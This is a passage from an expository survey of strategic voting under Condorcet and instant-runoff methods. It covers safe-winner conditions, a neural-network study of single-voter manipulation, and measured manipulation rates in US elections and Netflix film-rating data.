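No other coalition plan would work against A under Minimax or Nanson's method, because A is a set-safe Condorcet winner. Durand devised the profile to show that this condition does not protect a winner under every Condorcet method. His example is Dodgson's method, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. After the burying, B needs 15 swaps, while A needs at least 22 because D or E stands between C and A on the ballots where A could overtake C with the fewest swaps.

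Under Black's method, only 26 of the 36 need to bury A. A and C then tie at 50 votes each, so A is no longer the Condorcet winner and the Borda scores decide. Under Borda alone, ten buriers would be enough to put B ahead. The majority test therefore makes the plan harder, but it is the only real obstacle, since any group large enough to defeat it is also large enough for B to win on Borda scores.

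The buriers can also reduce their risk by ranking C lower. If they report B-C-D-E-A, C finishes only four points behind B. If they report B-D-E-C-A instead, C still beats A, but C's score falls to 212.

### An instant-runoff fallback

In the 100-voter election where burying worked under Minimax, it fails under Condorcet–instant-runoff. When B's 48 supporters report B-C-A, the cycle appears as before and the instant runoff begins. B has 48 first places, A has 35 and C has 17, so C is eliminated. C's supporters rank A next, and A beats B by 52 to 48. The 48 insincere ballots count for B in both rounds, so where they rank A doesn't affect the runoff.

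To get A removed first, B's supporters would have to put C first on some ballots. This can't work, because B and C would each need at least 35 first places and have only 65 supporters altogether. If 19 of B's 48 supporters report C-B-A and the other 29 report B-C-A, B has the fewest first places and is eliminated. C, the last choice of B's supporters, then beats A by 65 to 35.

Burying also fails in the five-candidate profile. D and E have no first-place votes and C has 24, so all three are eliminated, and A beats B by 64 to 36.

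Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, compares four close relatives of Condorcet–instant-runoff. (Hare is another name for instant runoff.)

- Benham's method removes the candidate with the fewest first places, one at a time, until some remaining candidate beats all the others who remain.
- Smith–instant-runoff removes everyone outside the Smith set and then holds an instant runoff.
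- Tideman's method alternates between the two steps: it removes everyone outside the Smith set, then the candidate with the fewest first places, then works out the Smith set again, and so on.
- Woodall's method holds an instant runoff among all the candidates and elects the member of the Smith set who lasts longest in it.

These four always elect a member of the Smith set, which Condorcet–instant-runoff does not always do. With three candidates and no ties, all five methods agree, but with more candidates they can differ. Suppose six voters rank the candidates D-A-B-C, five rank them B-C-A-D and four rank them C-A-B-D. A, B and C form a cycle, and each beats D by 9 to 6. Benham's and Woodall's methods elect B, because A has no first places and is eliminated first. Smith–instant-runoff and Tideman's method remove D first, which gives A six first places, and A wins.

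### Super Condorcet winners

In the 100-voter election, A survives because 35 first places out of 100 are more than a third, and the candidate with the fewest of three can never have more than a third. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, extends this to any number of candidates. With *n* voters, A is a super Condorcet winner if, for every group of *k* candidates that includes A and at least one rival,

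(voters who prefer A to everyone else in the group) > *n*/*k*.

For groups of two, this is the definition of a Condorcet winner. For larger groups, A must have more than an average share of first places if only the candidates in that group stood. With five candidates, there are 15 groups to check.

Suppose a coalition wants to elect D instead of a super Condorcet winner A. In any round that includes D, the voters who rank A first among the remaining candidates prefer A to D, so they are outside the coalition and their ballots stay the same. A therefore still has more first places than average and cannot be eliminated while D remains. So instant runoff is immune to coalitional manipulation when there is a super Condorcet winner.

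The same argument applies to the Condorcet methods built on instant runoff. A still beats D, so D cannot pass the majority test. D also cannot be in the Smith set without A, so methods that remove candidates outside the Smith set never remove A while keeping D. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Not every Condorcet method with elimination rounds has this protection. In each round, Viennot's method compares the two candidates with the fewest first places and eliminates the one who loses head to head. If B's 48 supporters bury A in the 100-voter election, those two candidates are A and C. C beats A by 65 to 35, and B then beats C by 83 to 17. The burying succeeds even though A is a super Condorcet winner, because the head-to-head result between A and C depends on where the buriers rank A.

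An instant-runoff fallback does little to protect a Condorcet winner with few first places. In the race between Red, Purple and Blue, Purple has only 25 of the 100 first places. If 20 of Red's 45 supporters rank Purple last, Purple and Blue tie, there is no Condorcet winner, and the instant runoff removes Purple and elects Red. Minimax is more resistant, since the same plan needs 26 voters.

Candidates like Purple are common when opinions fall along a single line. Green-Armytage simulated elections with 99 voters and three candidates to find how often a coalition could manipulate the result with all its members casting the same ballot. With one dimension of opinion, this was possible in 14.0% of elections under the four relatives of Condorcet–instant-runoff and 15.2% under Minimax. With two dimensions, the figures were 3.8% and 19.1%.

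### When every Condorcet method is safe

A stronger condition protects the Condorcet winner whatever the fallback. Durand and colleagues call A a resistant Condorcet winner if, for every pair of rivals D and E,

(voters who prefer A to both D and E) > *n*/2.

D and E may be the same candidate, so A must beat everyone head to head. Durand and colleagues prove that A is a resistant Condorcet winner exactly when every Condorcet method elects A and is immune to coalitional manipulation.

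One direction has a short proof. If a coalition wants to elect D, everyone who prefers A to both D and another candidate E votes sincerely. For every E, these voters are more than half the electorate, so A still beats both D and E. A therefore remains the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet method elects A.

For the other direction, suppose A is the Condorcet winner but at most half the voters prefer A to both D and E. Choose the names so that E does not beat D. Everyone who prefers D to A now reports D first, E second, A third and the others below. The altered ballots have no Condorcet winner:

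- A does not beat E, because only the voters who prefer A to both D and E still rank A above E.
- D still loses to A, because the coalition already ranked D above A.
- E still does not beat D, because every altered ballot ranks D above E.
- Every other candidate still loses to A, because no altered ballot ranks them above A.

A Condorcet method may elect anyone when there is no Condorcet winner, so some Condorcet method elects D here. The coalition succeeds under that method but may fail under the one in use. In the five-candidate profile, A is not resistant because only 40 voters prefer A to both B and C, so B's supporters can succeed under Black's method, though not under Nanson's.

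A resistant winner is always set-safe, and therefore pair-safe, because no pair of rivals produces a shortfall. With three candidates, being resistant means being the first choice of more than half the voters. With more candidates, a resistant winner can be the first choice of very few voters. In a nine-voter example from Durand, one voter ranks A first. Each of four other candidates is the favourite of two voters, who all rank A second. Seven voters prefer A to any given rival, and five prefer A to both candidates in any given pair.

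In that example A is not a super Condorcet winner, because A has only one of the nine first places, which is less than a fifth. But in the 100-voter election A is a super Condorcet winner and is not even pair-safe. Neither property implies the other, so a Condorcet winner who is safe under instant runoff may be at risk under Minimax.

### Adding a majority test never opens a new opportunity

Any voting method can serve as the fallback after a majority test. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, and Durand and his co-authors independently proved that adding the test does not make a method more vulnerable to insincere voting, provided that a majority that knows how everyone else will vote can already elect any candidate it chooses. Nearly all common methods meet this condition. Under Borda, for example, members of the majority can cancel each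 opposing ballot by casting its reverse, and the remaining members can then rank their candidate first.

For such a method, call it X, the theorem says that if no coalition can manipulate X in some profile, no coalition can manipulate X with the test added in that profile. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose X elects A and no coalition can change this to its advantage. Then no majority prefers any other candidate to A, because that majority could have elected its candidate under X. Nobody except A can be the Condorcet winner, so X with the test also elects A.
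2. A coalition that prefers B to A cannot make B the Condorcet winner. At most half the voters prefer B to A, and they already rank B above A.
3. B could therefore win only through the fallback, which is X itself. But then the same ballots would elect B under X, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can manipulate X.

The condition matters because a majority cannot always control the result under some methods, such as anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Suppose 48 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 49 rank them B-C-A and 3 rank them C-A-B. B wins with three last places. The 51 voters who prefer A to B cannot elect A, because A already has 49 last places and they have too few ballots to give both B and C as many. If officials add a majority test, B still wins on the sincere ballots because they form a cycle. But the three C-A-B voters can now elect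 A by ranking A first, since A then has 51 first places and passes the test.

Adding the majority test protects many methods from manipulation in some elections. If a method X elects someone else when there is a resistant winner, a majority prefers the resistant winner and can manipulate X, while X with the test is immune in that election. Durand and colleagues construct a 17-candidate profile in which plurality, Borda, instant runoff and several other methods fail to elect the resistant winner. For instant runoff, the nine-voter example is enough to show this, because A is eliminated in the first round.

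With only three candidates, however, Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that adding the test to instant runoff does not change which profiles a coalition can manipulate. A Condorcet winner A can lose a three-candidate instant runoff only by being eliminated first, with at most a third of the first-place votes. Suppose B then wins, whether the ballots are sincere or not. If everyone who prefers B to A puts A last, only the voters who rank A first still rank A above C. C then beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner and the fallback elects B.

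In Purple's race, for example, Red wins under instant runoff, and Blue's supporters can compromise on Purple. Adding the majority test makes Purple win, but Red's supporters can then bury Purple.

The test still changes candidates' incentives. Under instant runoff, Blue could make Purple win by withdrawing. When a method elects the Condorcet winner, no losing candidate can change the result by withdrawing, because the winner still beats everyone left. In Green-Armytage's simulations with nine candidates, some losing candidate could gain by withdrawing in 15.1% of elections under instant runoff and in 1.5% under the Condorcet methods based on it.

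The theorem compares a method only with its own modified version. Not every Condorcet method is harder to manipulate than every other method. In the 100-voter election, for example, Minimax can be manipulated and instant runoff cannot. But the theorem does imply that, among methods that meet the condition, we can limit the search for the least manipulable to Condorcet methods. That search may not produce a single answer, since each of two methods may be open to manipulation in profiles where the other is safe.

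When ballots rank some candidates equal, the theorem holds if the test requires the winner to have the support of more than half of all voters against each rival. A weaker test requires only more supporters than opponents in each of these comparisons, ignoring indifferent voters. Durand and colleagues give a 100-voter profile in which instant runoff is immune to manipulation, but adding the weaker test makes it manipulable. The choice of test could therefore decide whether the guarantee applies in an election where many voters leave candidates unranked.

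### What an instant-runoff fallback costs

A method is monotonic if ranking a candidate lower can never make that candidate win. Black's method is monotonic, and the methods that combine the majority test with instant runoff are not. Green-Armytage gives an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Sincere ranking | After two voters change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A-B-C | A-B-C |
| 10 | B-C-A | 8 B-C-A, 2 C-B-A |
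| 6 | C-A-B | C-A-B |

The sincere ballots form a cycle. C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, so A wins, beating B by 13 to 10. If two of B's supporters demote B to second place, behind C, the cycle remains, but A now has seven first places against eight each for B and C. A is eliminated, and B beats C by 15 to 8. The two voters get their favourite elected by ranking it lower. This tactic is neither burying nor compromising, and it requires a precise forecast, because if four voters did the same, B would have the fewest first places and C would win.

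The majority test limits this problem. Durand and colleagues point out that, in any Condorcet method, monotonicity can fail only between two profiles that both lack a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner who is raised on some ballots remains the Condorcet winner, and raising one candidate cannot make another the Condorcet winner. If sincere cycles are as rare as they appear to be in past ballots, few elections would be exposed to such failures.

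Voting can also backfire. Suppose four voters rank the candidates A-B-C, five rank them B-C-A and six rank them C-A-B. This creates a cycle, so the method falls back on instant runoff, which eliminates A, and B beats C by 9 to 6. If two more A-B-C voters turn up, instant runoff eliminates B first, and C, their last choice, beats A by 11 to 6. Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet method can always prevent voters from getting a worse result by taking part.

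Another defect of Smith–instant-runoff and Tideman's method is that ballots listing only one candidate can make that candidate lose. In Green-Armytage's example, eight voters rank the candidates A-C-B-D, three rank them B-A-C-D, seven rank them C-B-D-A and five rank them D-B-A-C. A wins. If two more voters list only A, A beats D and D drops out of the Smith set. The five ballots that rank D first then count for B, so B is no longer eliminated first, and B wins. This cannot happen under Benham's and Woodall's methods, because extra ballots listing only A cannot cause A to be eliminated sooner or change the order in which other candidates are eliminated before A wins.

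## One voter with partial information: the neural-network experiment

Almost every manipulation described so far assumes that the manipulators know how everyone else will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) study a single voter who has only partial information, such as an opinion poll. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to choose this voter's ballot and measured how much the voter gained on average. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program tunes on examples. The simulated elections have three to six candidates and only 5 to 21 voters, because one ballot almost never changes a large election.

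The experiment covers plurality, instant runoff, Borda count and five Condorcet methods: Black's method, Minimax, Split Cycle, Stable Voting and the strict version of Nanson's method. If a method leaves several candidates tied, an even lottery picks the winner. Everyone except the manipulator votes sincerely.

### What the voter knows

Each network receives the manipulator's utilities, which are numbers for how much the voter values each candidate, and one kind of information about the sincere ballots. Two elections with nine voters illustrate the six kinds:

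| Ranking | Election 1 | Election 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 2 | 4 |
| B-A-C | 2 | 0 |
| B-C-A | 2 | 2 |
| C-A-B | 3 | 1 |
| C-B-A | 0 | 2 |

| Information | Election 1 | Election 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality scores (first places) | A 2, B 4, C 3 | A 4, B 2, C 3 |
| Plurality ranking | B, C, A | A, C, B |
| Majority matrix (who beats whom) | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | The same |
| Qualitative margins (order of the margins by size) | B over C largest, the other two equal | The same |
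| Margin matrix | A over B 1, B over C 3, C over A 1 | The same |
| Sincere winner (here under instant runoff) | B | C |

A voter who knew every ballot could try each possible ranking and pick the one with the best result. None of the six kinds of information reveals every ballot, but under some methods the voter doesn't need to know every ballot. Borda scores and the results of all five Condorcet methods depend only on the margins, so a voter who knows the exact margins and their own ballot can work out the result of casting any other ballot. If a network with the margin matrix falls short of the best possible result under one of these six methods, the cause is the difficulty of learning, since the network has all the information it needs. Under instant runoff, no single item in the table is enough to work out the effect of a different ballot.

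A network outputs a probability for every ranking the voter could submit, from 6 rankings with three candidates to 720 with six. The voter casts the ranking with the highest probability.

Holliday and colleagues tried 26 network sizes, with one to three layers of between 4 and 512 units each. With six candidates and the margin matrix as input, the smallest network has about 3,800 weights and the largest, which has a single layer of 512 units, about 390,000. They treat the size a network needs as a measure of how hard a method is to exploit. One network for each combination of method, electorate size, number of candidates, kind of information and network size makes 29,952 networks, and they repeated this for three models of voters' preferences:

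- In the uniform model, every utility is a random number between 0 and 1, so the rankings follow impartial culture.
- In the Mallows model, ballots scatter around one shared ranking, and a ballot is less likely the more pairs it puts in the opposite order. A setting of 0 would make all ballots identical, and a setting of 1 would give impartial culture. Holliday and colleagues used 0.8, so the voters agree only weakly.
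- In the spatial model, voters and candidates have random positions on a plane, most of them near the centre. A voter's utility for a candidate falls with the square of the distance between them.

### Measuring the gain

The study's measure is the profitability of a ballot:

profitability = (expected utility with the chosen ballot − expected utility with the sincere ballot) ÷ (utility of the voter's best candidate − utility of the worst)

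In the five-voter profile from the section on Split Cycle, the last voter ranks the candidates B-A-C. Suppose this voter values B at 0.9, A at 0.6 and C at 0.1. A sincere ballot elects A, which is worth 0.6. Burying A produces a tie between A and B, worth 0.75 on average, so the profitability is 0.15 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.19.

Profitability can also be negative. If voter 1 in the three-voter profile values A at 1, C at 0.8 and B at 0, replacing a certain win for C with Split Cycle's three-way tie has a profitability of −0.2.

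Holliday and colleagues average this number over thousands of random elections, drawing more until the standard error is below 0.0005. They prefer this average to counting how often a network casts an insincere ballot, because many insincere ballots achieve nothing. The average also depends on how often one vote can matter, unlike the conditional incentive of Wang and colleagues, which divides by that probability.

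The benchmark is the average profitability of an ideal manipulator, who knows every ballot and always casts one of the best possible replies. The ideal manipulator never does worse than a sincere voter, but a network can.

The training target makes such losses more likely. In each training election, Holliday and colleagues label every ballot that gives the voter the best attainable result as correct and all others as wrong, and training raises the total probability that the network gives to correct ballots. When the voter cannot improve the result, any ballot that leaves it unchanged is correct, including the sincere one. A ballot that falls slightly short of the best result is treated the same as one that elects the voter's last choice. A network could always score zero by ranking the candidates in order of utility, but the training does not favour sincere ballots as such. The researchers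 also tried accepting as correct any ballot that improved on the sincere result, and found no visible difference.

### Borda is easy to exploit, and so is Black's method

The average gains are small even with full information, because in most elections one voter cannot change the result. In the uniform model, the ideal manipulator gained at most about 0.06 under any method, averaged over all electorate sizes and numbers of candidates. With six candidates, the gain under the most exploitable method was about 0.09.

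Plurality and especially Borda were highly exploitable even by voters who knew only the majority matrix. The candidates with the most head-to-head wins usually have the highest Borda scores, so a voter can make a good guess at the leaders from the matrix, then rank the preferred leader first and the other last. Knowing the margins as well helped noticeably only under Borda and Black's method, and knowing just their order was about as useful as knowing their exact sizes. Networks also needed fewer units to gain from insincere voting under Borda than under Stable Voting.

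Holliday and colleagues attribute the weakness of Black's method to its Borda fallback. Committees often need this fallback because two leading candidates tie. If ten voters are each equally likely to prefer either of two candidates, they split 5–5 about a quarter of the time.

Information about first places was much less useful to the networks than information about majorities. With three candidates, plurality scores helped under several methods, but with six they helped only under plurality itself and perhaps marginally under Borda. Under plurality, the candidates' ranking by first places was about as useful as their exact scores.

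### The most resistant Condorcet methods

Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight methods overall, but in the uniform and Mallows models, large enough networks learned to profit under all eight using only the majority matrix. This includes Nanson's method, although manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow without limit. Gains were largest in the uniform model, smaller in the Mallows model and smallest in the spatial model, where even the best networks failed to profit under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

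For each combination, the main charts show only the best of the 26 network sizes. This can make a method look slightly more exploitable than it is, though probably by no more than about 0.001, because the standard errors are so small. It also makes the failures in the spatial model more convincing, since none of the 26 sizes worked there, but they don't prove that a voter could never profit. The margin matrix contains everything such a voter needs under these three methods, so a network that averages less than zero has learned badly. A different training target might have taught it to vote sincerely in doubtful cases and manipulate only in clear ones.

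Most elections in the spatial model have a Condorcet winner, which could explain why Condorcet methods are so resistant to manipulation there. In a footnote, Holliday and colleagues give two reasons for caution about this explanation. First, a voter can still have an incentive to create a majority cycle and so replace the Condorcet winner, although they conclude that such chances must be rare and hard to learn to exploit. Second, the networks did profit under Stable Voting, which also always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

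A single voter rarely has a chance to gain by voting insincerely against a Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, one ballot can at most turn the winner's narrowest wins into draws, so the voter never gains under Minimax, Nanson, Split Cycle or Stable Voting. With an odd number, the voter has a chance only if the winner beats some candidate by a single vote, and the best possible result under Minimax or Split Cycle is then a tie that includes the winner.

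### Stable Voting with ten voters and with eleven

Holliday and colleagues found that a lone voter could hardly gain at all under Stable Voting with 11 voters, but could gain more with 10. They point out that an even number of voters allows head-to-head ties, and that Stable Voting resolves more of these than methods like Minimax do. Consider ten voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C |
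| 4 | B-A-C |
| 1 | C-A-B |
| 1 | C-B-A |

A and B tie at 5–5, and each beats C by 8 to 2. All five Condorcet methods leave A and B tied. If one of the B-A-C voters buries A by reporting B-C-A, A still ties with B, but A's win over C shrinks to 7–3. Stable Voting starts with the contest that has the largest margin, which is now B against C. Since B would still be among the winners if C withdrew, B wins alone. The voter has turned an even lottery between A and B into a certain win for B, their favourite.

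The same ballot succeeds under Black's method because the Borda scores decide the winner and B now leads 13 to 12. It does not help under Minimax or Split Cycle, where A and B still have no losses, or under Nanson's method, which removes C in the first round and leaves A and B tied, as before.

The three methods that do not break this tie are also the three under which the networks could not gain by voting insincerely in the spatial model. Half of the electorate sizes in the experiment are even, and head-to-head ties can happen however voters form their opinions. Tie-breaking probably accounts for much of the difference between Stable Voting and Split Cycle, though Holliday and colleagues did not test this directly.

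The treatment of ties matters under instant runoff too. The main experiment uses a version that follows every possible way of breaking a tie for last place and declares all the resulting winners tied. An earlier version of the study also included a variant that removes all candidates tied for last place at once. That variant was more exploitable with three candidates and ten voters. For example, if B has four first places and A and C have three each, the variant removes both A and C, and B wins. If one voter whose true ranking is C-A-B reports A-C-B instead, the variant removes only C, and A has a chance to beat B.

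### Why instant runoff is hard to exploit from a poll

An ideal manipulator gained more under instant runoff than under Minimax or Split Cycle. One reason is that instant runoff can eliminate the Condorcet winner and elect a candidate whom a majority likes less. Voters who rank that candidate last can then elect the Condorcet winner by compromising, and in a committee a single ballot may be enough to change who is eliminated. A Condorcet method always elects the Condorcet winner, and voters who rank this winner last can't change the result because they can't rank the winner any lower.

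The networks could not find most of these opportunities. With the majority matrix or either kind of margin information, their absolute gains were slightly lower under instant runoff than under Minimax and Split Cycle, although there was more to gain under instant runoff.

The two nine-voter elections show why. In each, a C-A-B voter considers reporting A-C-B. In Election 1, the sincere ballots eliminate A, and B, the voter's last choice, beats C by 6 to 3. The insincere ballot gives A three first places and leaves C with two, so C is eliminated and A beats B by 5 to 4. In Election 2, the sincere ballots eliminate B, and C, the voter's favourite, beats A by 5 to 4. The insincere ballot gives A five first places and an immediate win. The insincere ballot therefore helps the voter in Election 1 and hurts them in Election 2, but the two elections have identical margins, so a voter who knows only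 the margins cannot tell whether it will help.

The same margins are enough under Minimax. In both elections, A and B tie under sincere voting, each with a worst loss of 1. If the voter reports A-C-B, A beats C by 5 to 4 and becomes the Condorcet winner.

Plurality scores aren't enough under instant runoff either. If the two A-B-C voters in Election 1 ranked the candidates A-C-B instead, the scores would not change, but C would win the sincere election by 5 to 4, and the compromise would make the voter's favourite lose. A voter needs to know both who will be eliminated first and how the remaining candidates compare to predict the effect, but each network received only one kind of information.

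Networks told only who would win if everyone voted sincerely achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, but about zero or less under Minimax and Split Cycle. The two nine-voter elections also differ in how useful this information is. A voter who learns that their last choice is winning cannot get a worse result by moving a compromise candidate to the top. Under a Condorcet method, this tactic fails against a Condorcet winner, so the voter can only try burying, which is risky.

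In Holliday and colleagues' results, a voter with full information gains less from an insincere ballot under Minimax and Split Cycle than under instant runoff, but a voter who knows only the majorities or margins gains about equally little under all three.

### What the experiment leaves out

The ideal manipulator's gain increased with each added candidate, from three to six. Under most methods, the networks' gains grew only up to four or five candidates, and the networks captured a shrinking share of the ideal gain. The researchers could not go beyond six candidates, because seven allow 5,040 rankings and their approach needs one output for each. They plan to use reinforcement learning, which would reward a network for the results of its ballots instead of marking each ballot right or wrong.

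Holliday and colleagues also trained too few generations of networks to claim statistical significance for the comparisons between methods, though two further generations, with new starting weights and new elections, gave qualitatively similar results. Other kinds of network might do better, and people may find different things hard than networks do. However, Holliday and colleagues cite work suggesting that people easily learn what networks easily learn, and they note that a voter could use a network as an adviser.

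The study's most important restriction is that only one voter manipulates. In the 100-voter election from the section on Minimax, a lone voter gains nothing, so the election would add zero to Minimax's average profitability. But 36 voters together can make their favourite win under Minimax, while instant runoff is immune in that election. A method's resistance to a committee member acting alone is therefore poor evidence that it would resist a campaign. The study also does not cover committees in which several members vote insincerely at once, where a poll of sincere preferences would mislead everyone who relied on it.

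*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) later took up parts of this work, with one neural network serving as the voting method and another casting strategic ballots against it. The aim is to discover new methods that treat all voters and all candidates alike, serve voters' interests well and still work when people vote strategically.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of language models as voters. The model receives its own true ranking, the four other ballots, the voting method and the tie-breaking order, and must submit a ballot. A program checks its answer against every possible ballot (at most 120). The test has 600 elections with three to five candidates, and in exactly half of them the voter can gain by misreporting. Of the five voting methods covered, only Copeland's is a Condorcet method.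 The researchers have published baselines but no results for language models.

One of their baselines, a random ballot, helps to explain the results for instant runoff. When an opportunity exists, a random ballot exploits it 30% of the time under instant runoff, 22% under Copeland and 13% under Borda, although Holliday and colleagues' networks were far better at exploiting Borda than instant runoff. This fits the example of the two nine-voter elections, where the hard part was recognising the opportunity. The comparison is rough, because the test uses only 60 such elections for each method and always breaks ties in a fixed order.

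### When voters do not know the method

Voters may also be uncertain about the rules. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, consider a voter who knows every other ballot, but knows only that one of several methods will decide the result. This could happen to the last person to speak in a hiring committee whose chair has chosen a method in advance without announcing it. They define three kinds of manipulation:

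- A sure manipulation gives the voter a better result under every method in the set.
- A safe manipulation gives a result at least as good under every method, and a better one under at least one of them.
- An expected manipulation is more likely to improve the result than to worsen it, given the probability of each method.

One set of winners counts as better than another if the voter likes every candidate in the first set at least as much as every candidate in the second, and likes some candidate in the first more than some candidate in the second.

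With three candidates and four voters, some voter can gain by voting insincerely in 25% of all profiles under Borda and in 15% under the strict version of Nanson's method. If voters know only that one of these two methods will apply, no profile allows a sure manipulation. Holliday and Pacuit prove this for three candidates and four or more voters, and show that it also holds for Borda paired with Baldwin's method.

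For example, suppose four voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A. Borda elects C with 5 points, against 4 for B and 3 for A. If the first voter compromises by reporting B-A-C, B and C tie, which this voter prefers to C winning. Under Nanson's method the same ballot changes nothing, because A is the only candidate below average both before and after. A is eliminated either way, and B and C tie at 2–2. The proof shows that whenever a misreport improves the Borda result with three candidates, the same candidate is the only one below average on both sets of ballots, and the voter's sincere ballot already supports the candidate they prefer of the other two.

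The protection disappears with four candidates. In one of Holliday and Pacuit's examples, three voters rank the candidates A-B-C-D, B-D-C-A and C-A-B-D. Borda elects B, while Nanson's method leaves A, B and C tied. If the first voter reports A-D-B-C instead, A and B tie under Borda and A wins under Nanson's method, so the voter gains under both methods.

Uncertainty about the voting method can even encourage less cautious voters to misreport. With three candidates and seven voters, safe manipulations are available in more profiles when voters are unsure whether Borda or instant runoff will apply than when they know which one it is. Some misreports also work under many methods. If one voter ranks the candidates A-B-C-D, another ranks them B-D-C-A and two rank them C-A-B-D, ten common methods all elect C, including Borda, instant runoff, Minimax and both versions of Nanson's method. If the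 first voter instead reports B-D-C-A, all ten produce a tie between B and C, so keeping the choice among them secret would not deter this voter.

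## Coalitions in real ballots: US elections and film ratings

A single voter can almost never change the result of a public election, but a large group often can. Several researchers have measured how often by taking rankings that real people gave, treating them as sincere, and checking each profile for a group that could have voted insincerely to elect someone it preferred. The share of profiles with such a group, called the manipulation rate, varies greatly among Condorcet methods. In more than 126,000 three-way contests built from German opinion surveys, it is 2% for Condorcet–instant-runoff and 15% for Minimax.

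### How a program looks for a successful coalition

Durand does the checking with SVVAMP, a Python package for studying manipulation. Suppose A wins a profile when everybody votes sincerely. The program takes each losing candidate in turn. For candidate B, it works as follows:

1. Set aside the ballots of all voters who prefer B to A. Only these voters can belong to a coalition for B.
2. Keep every other ballot as it is.
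3. Find the smallest number of new ballots that would make B win if added to the ones kept.
4. Compare this number with the number of ballots set aside. If enough voters prefer B to A, a coalition could elect B.

In the 100-voter election from the section on Minimax, step 1 sets aside B's 48 supporters and leaves 35 A-B-C ballots and 17 C-A-B ballots. Under Minimax, B needs 36 new ballots, so B's 48 supporters are enough. Under Condorcet–instant-runoff, B needs 53 new ballots, one more than the other 52, so the 48 supporters cannot succeed.

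For many methods step 3 is NP-hard, and the program may find only a minimum number of ballots that B certainly needs and the number used by the best plan it has found. Suppose B needs at least 40 ballots and the best known plan uses 50. If 60 voters prefer B to A, a coalition could elect B, and if only 30 do, none could. If 45 do, the case is undecided. Manipulation rates are therefore often given as ranges. For Benham's method in US elections, a 2023 version of the program proved that coalitions could manipulate 3% of the profiles and could not manipulate 96%, leaving less than 1% undecided.

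The measure assumes a coalition that knows every other ballot, votes as a unit and meets no response from other voters. No real group has all these advantages, but the assumption means that the calculation needs only the rankings, with no guesses about polls, persuasion or loyalty. Green-Armytage and colleagues give this as a reason for using the measure. If this coalition cannot manipulate a profile, no less informed coalition can either, but a profile that it can manipulate may still be safe in practice.

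### Two collections of preferences

Durand's first collection contains 162 US elections held under instant runoff, for offices such as mayor, sheriff, city councillor and school director. FairVote, an organisation that promotes ranked-choice voting, gathered the ballots. The elections had 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters.

The second collection comes from film ratings that Netflix released for a competition. About 480,000 users had given roughly 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, to 17,770 films. Durand treats the films as candidates. Each profile starts with the film that the most users rated, then adds the film with the most raters in common with it, and so on up to the desired number. The voters are the users who rated every film in the profile. Durand then removes those films and builds the next profile, as long as at least 1,000 voters remain. This produces 2,243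 profiles with 3 to 11 films each.

Film ratings have an advantage over ballots because Netflix users had no election to win and had a good reason to rate honestly, since Netflix based its recommendations on their ratings. The US voters were trying to influence an election, but burying a rival achieves nothing under instant runoff, so they had little reason to distort the lower part of their rankings.

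Both collections contain incomplete rankings. Many US ballots let voters rank only three candidates, and anyone who rates 11 films on a five-star scale must give some of them the same rating. Durand puts tied and unranked candidates in random order and repeats this 62 times for each US election and five times for each film profile. Repetition reduces the effect of chance but does not increase the number of elections. Random ordering may make opinion look more evenly divided than it is, especially in races with many candidates, and evenly divided electorates tend to be easier to manipulate.

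More than 99% of the profiles in each collection have a Condorcet winner, so almost every manipulation of a Condorcet method in these data must involve burying that winner. The winner is resistant, meaning safe under every Condorcet method, in 41% of the US profiles but only 7% of the film profiles. Most resistant winners are the first choice of more than half the voters, which happens in 37% of the US profiles and 5% of the film profiles. The manipulation rate therefore depends on the Condorcet method, but it cannot exceed 59% in the US collection or 93% in the film collection.

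### How the Condorcet methods compare

In the 2023 computations, seven closely related methods had the lowest rates: instant runoff, a version of it in which voters vote again in every round, and the five Condorcet methods that fall back on instant runoff. Within each collection, their rates differed by less than three percentage points. Black's method came close to the ceilings of 59% and 93%, so it was almost as manipulable as a Condorcet method can be. Minimax and Schulze fell in between. Baldwin's method seemed less manipulable than Minimax and Nanson's seemed more so, but the program left too many profiles undecided to confirm either comparison.

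Durand has since improved the algorithms for several methods, including Nanson's and Baldwin's, and added others such as Kemeny–Young. In profiles with at least five candidates, the Condorcet methods without an instant-runoff fallback now form three groups:

- Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze have rates within half a percentage point of one another in both collections.
- Nanson, Baldwin and Kemeny–Young are equally close to one another, but at a higher rate than the first group.
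- Black, Copeland and Slater's method have the highest rates. Slater's method elects the top candidate of the ranking that contradicts the fewest head-to-head results, whatever their margins. The three differ by at most one point in the film data and by one to four points in the US data, depending on the undecided cases.

The 2023 gap between Nanson and Baldwin has therefore closed. Baldwin's apparent advantage over Minimax has also disappeared, which suggests that it came from the undecided profiles.

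The groups match the safe-winner conditions from earlier sections. Minimax's rate is very close to the share of profiles without a pair-safe winner, Nanson's to the share without a set-safe winner, and Black's to the share without a resistant winner. The conditions are only sufficient, but in these data some coalition can nearly always succeed when a method's condition fails. A pair-safe winner doesn't protect Viennot's method, yet its rate is almost the same as Minimax's.

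The number of candidates matters as much as the choice among these methods. With three films, Minimax, Nanson and plurality are equally manipulable. Their manipulation rates rise as films are added, Minimax's the least and plurality's the most, until plurality is more manipulable than even Black's method. A runoff between the top two candidates is as resistant as instant runoff with three films, but it becomes more manipulable than Minimax with seven or eight. Instant runoff's rate stays below 12% with 3 to 11 films.

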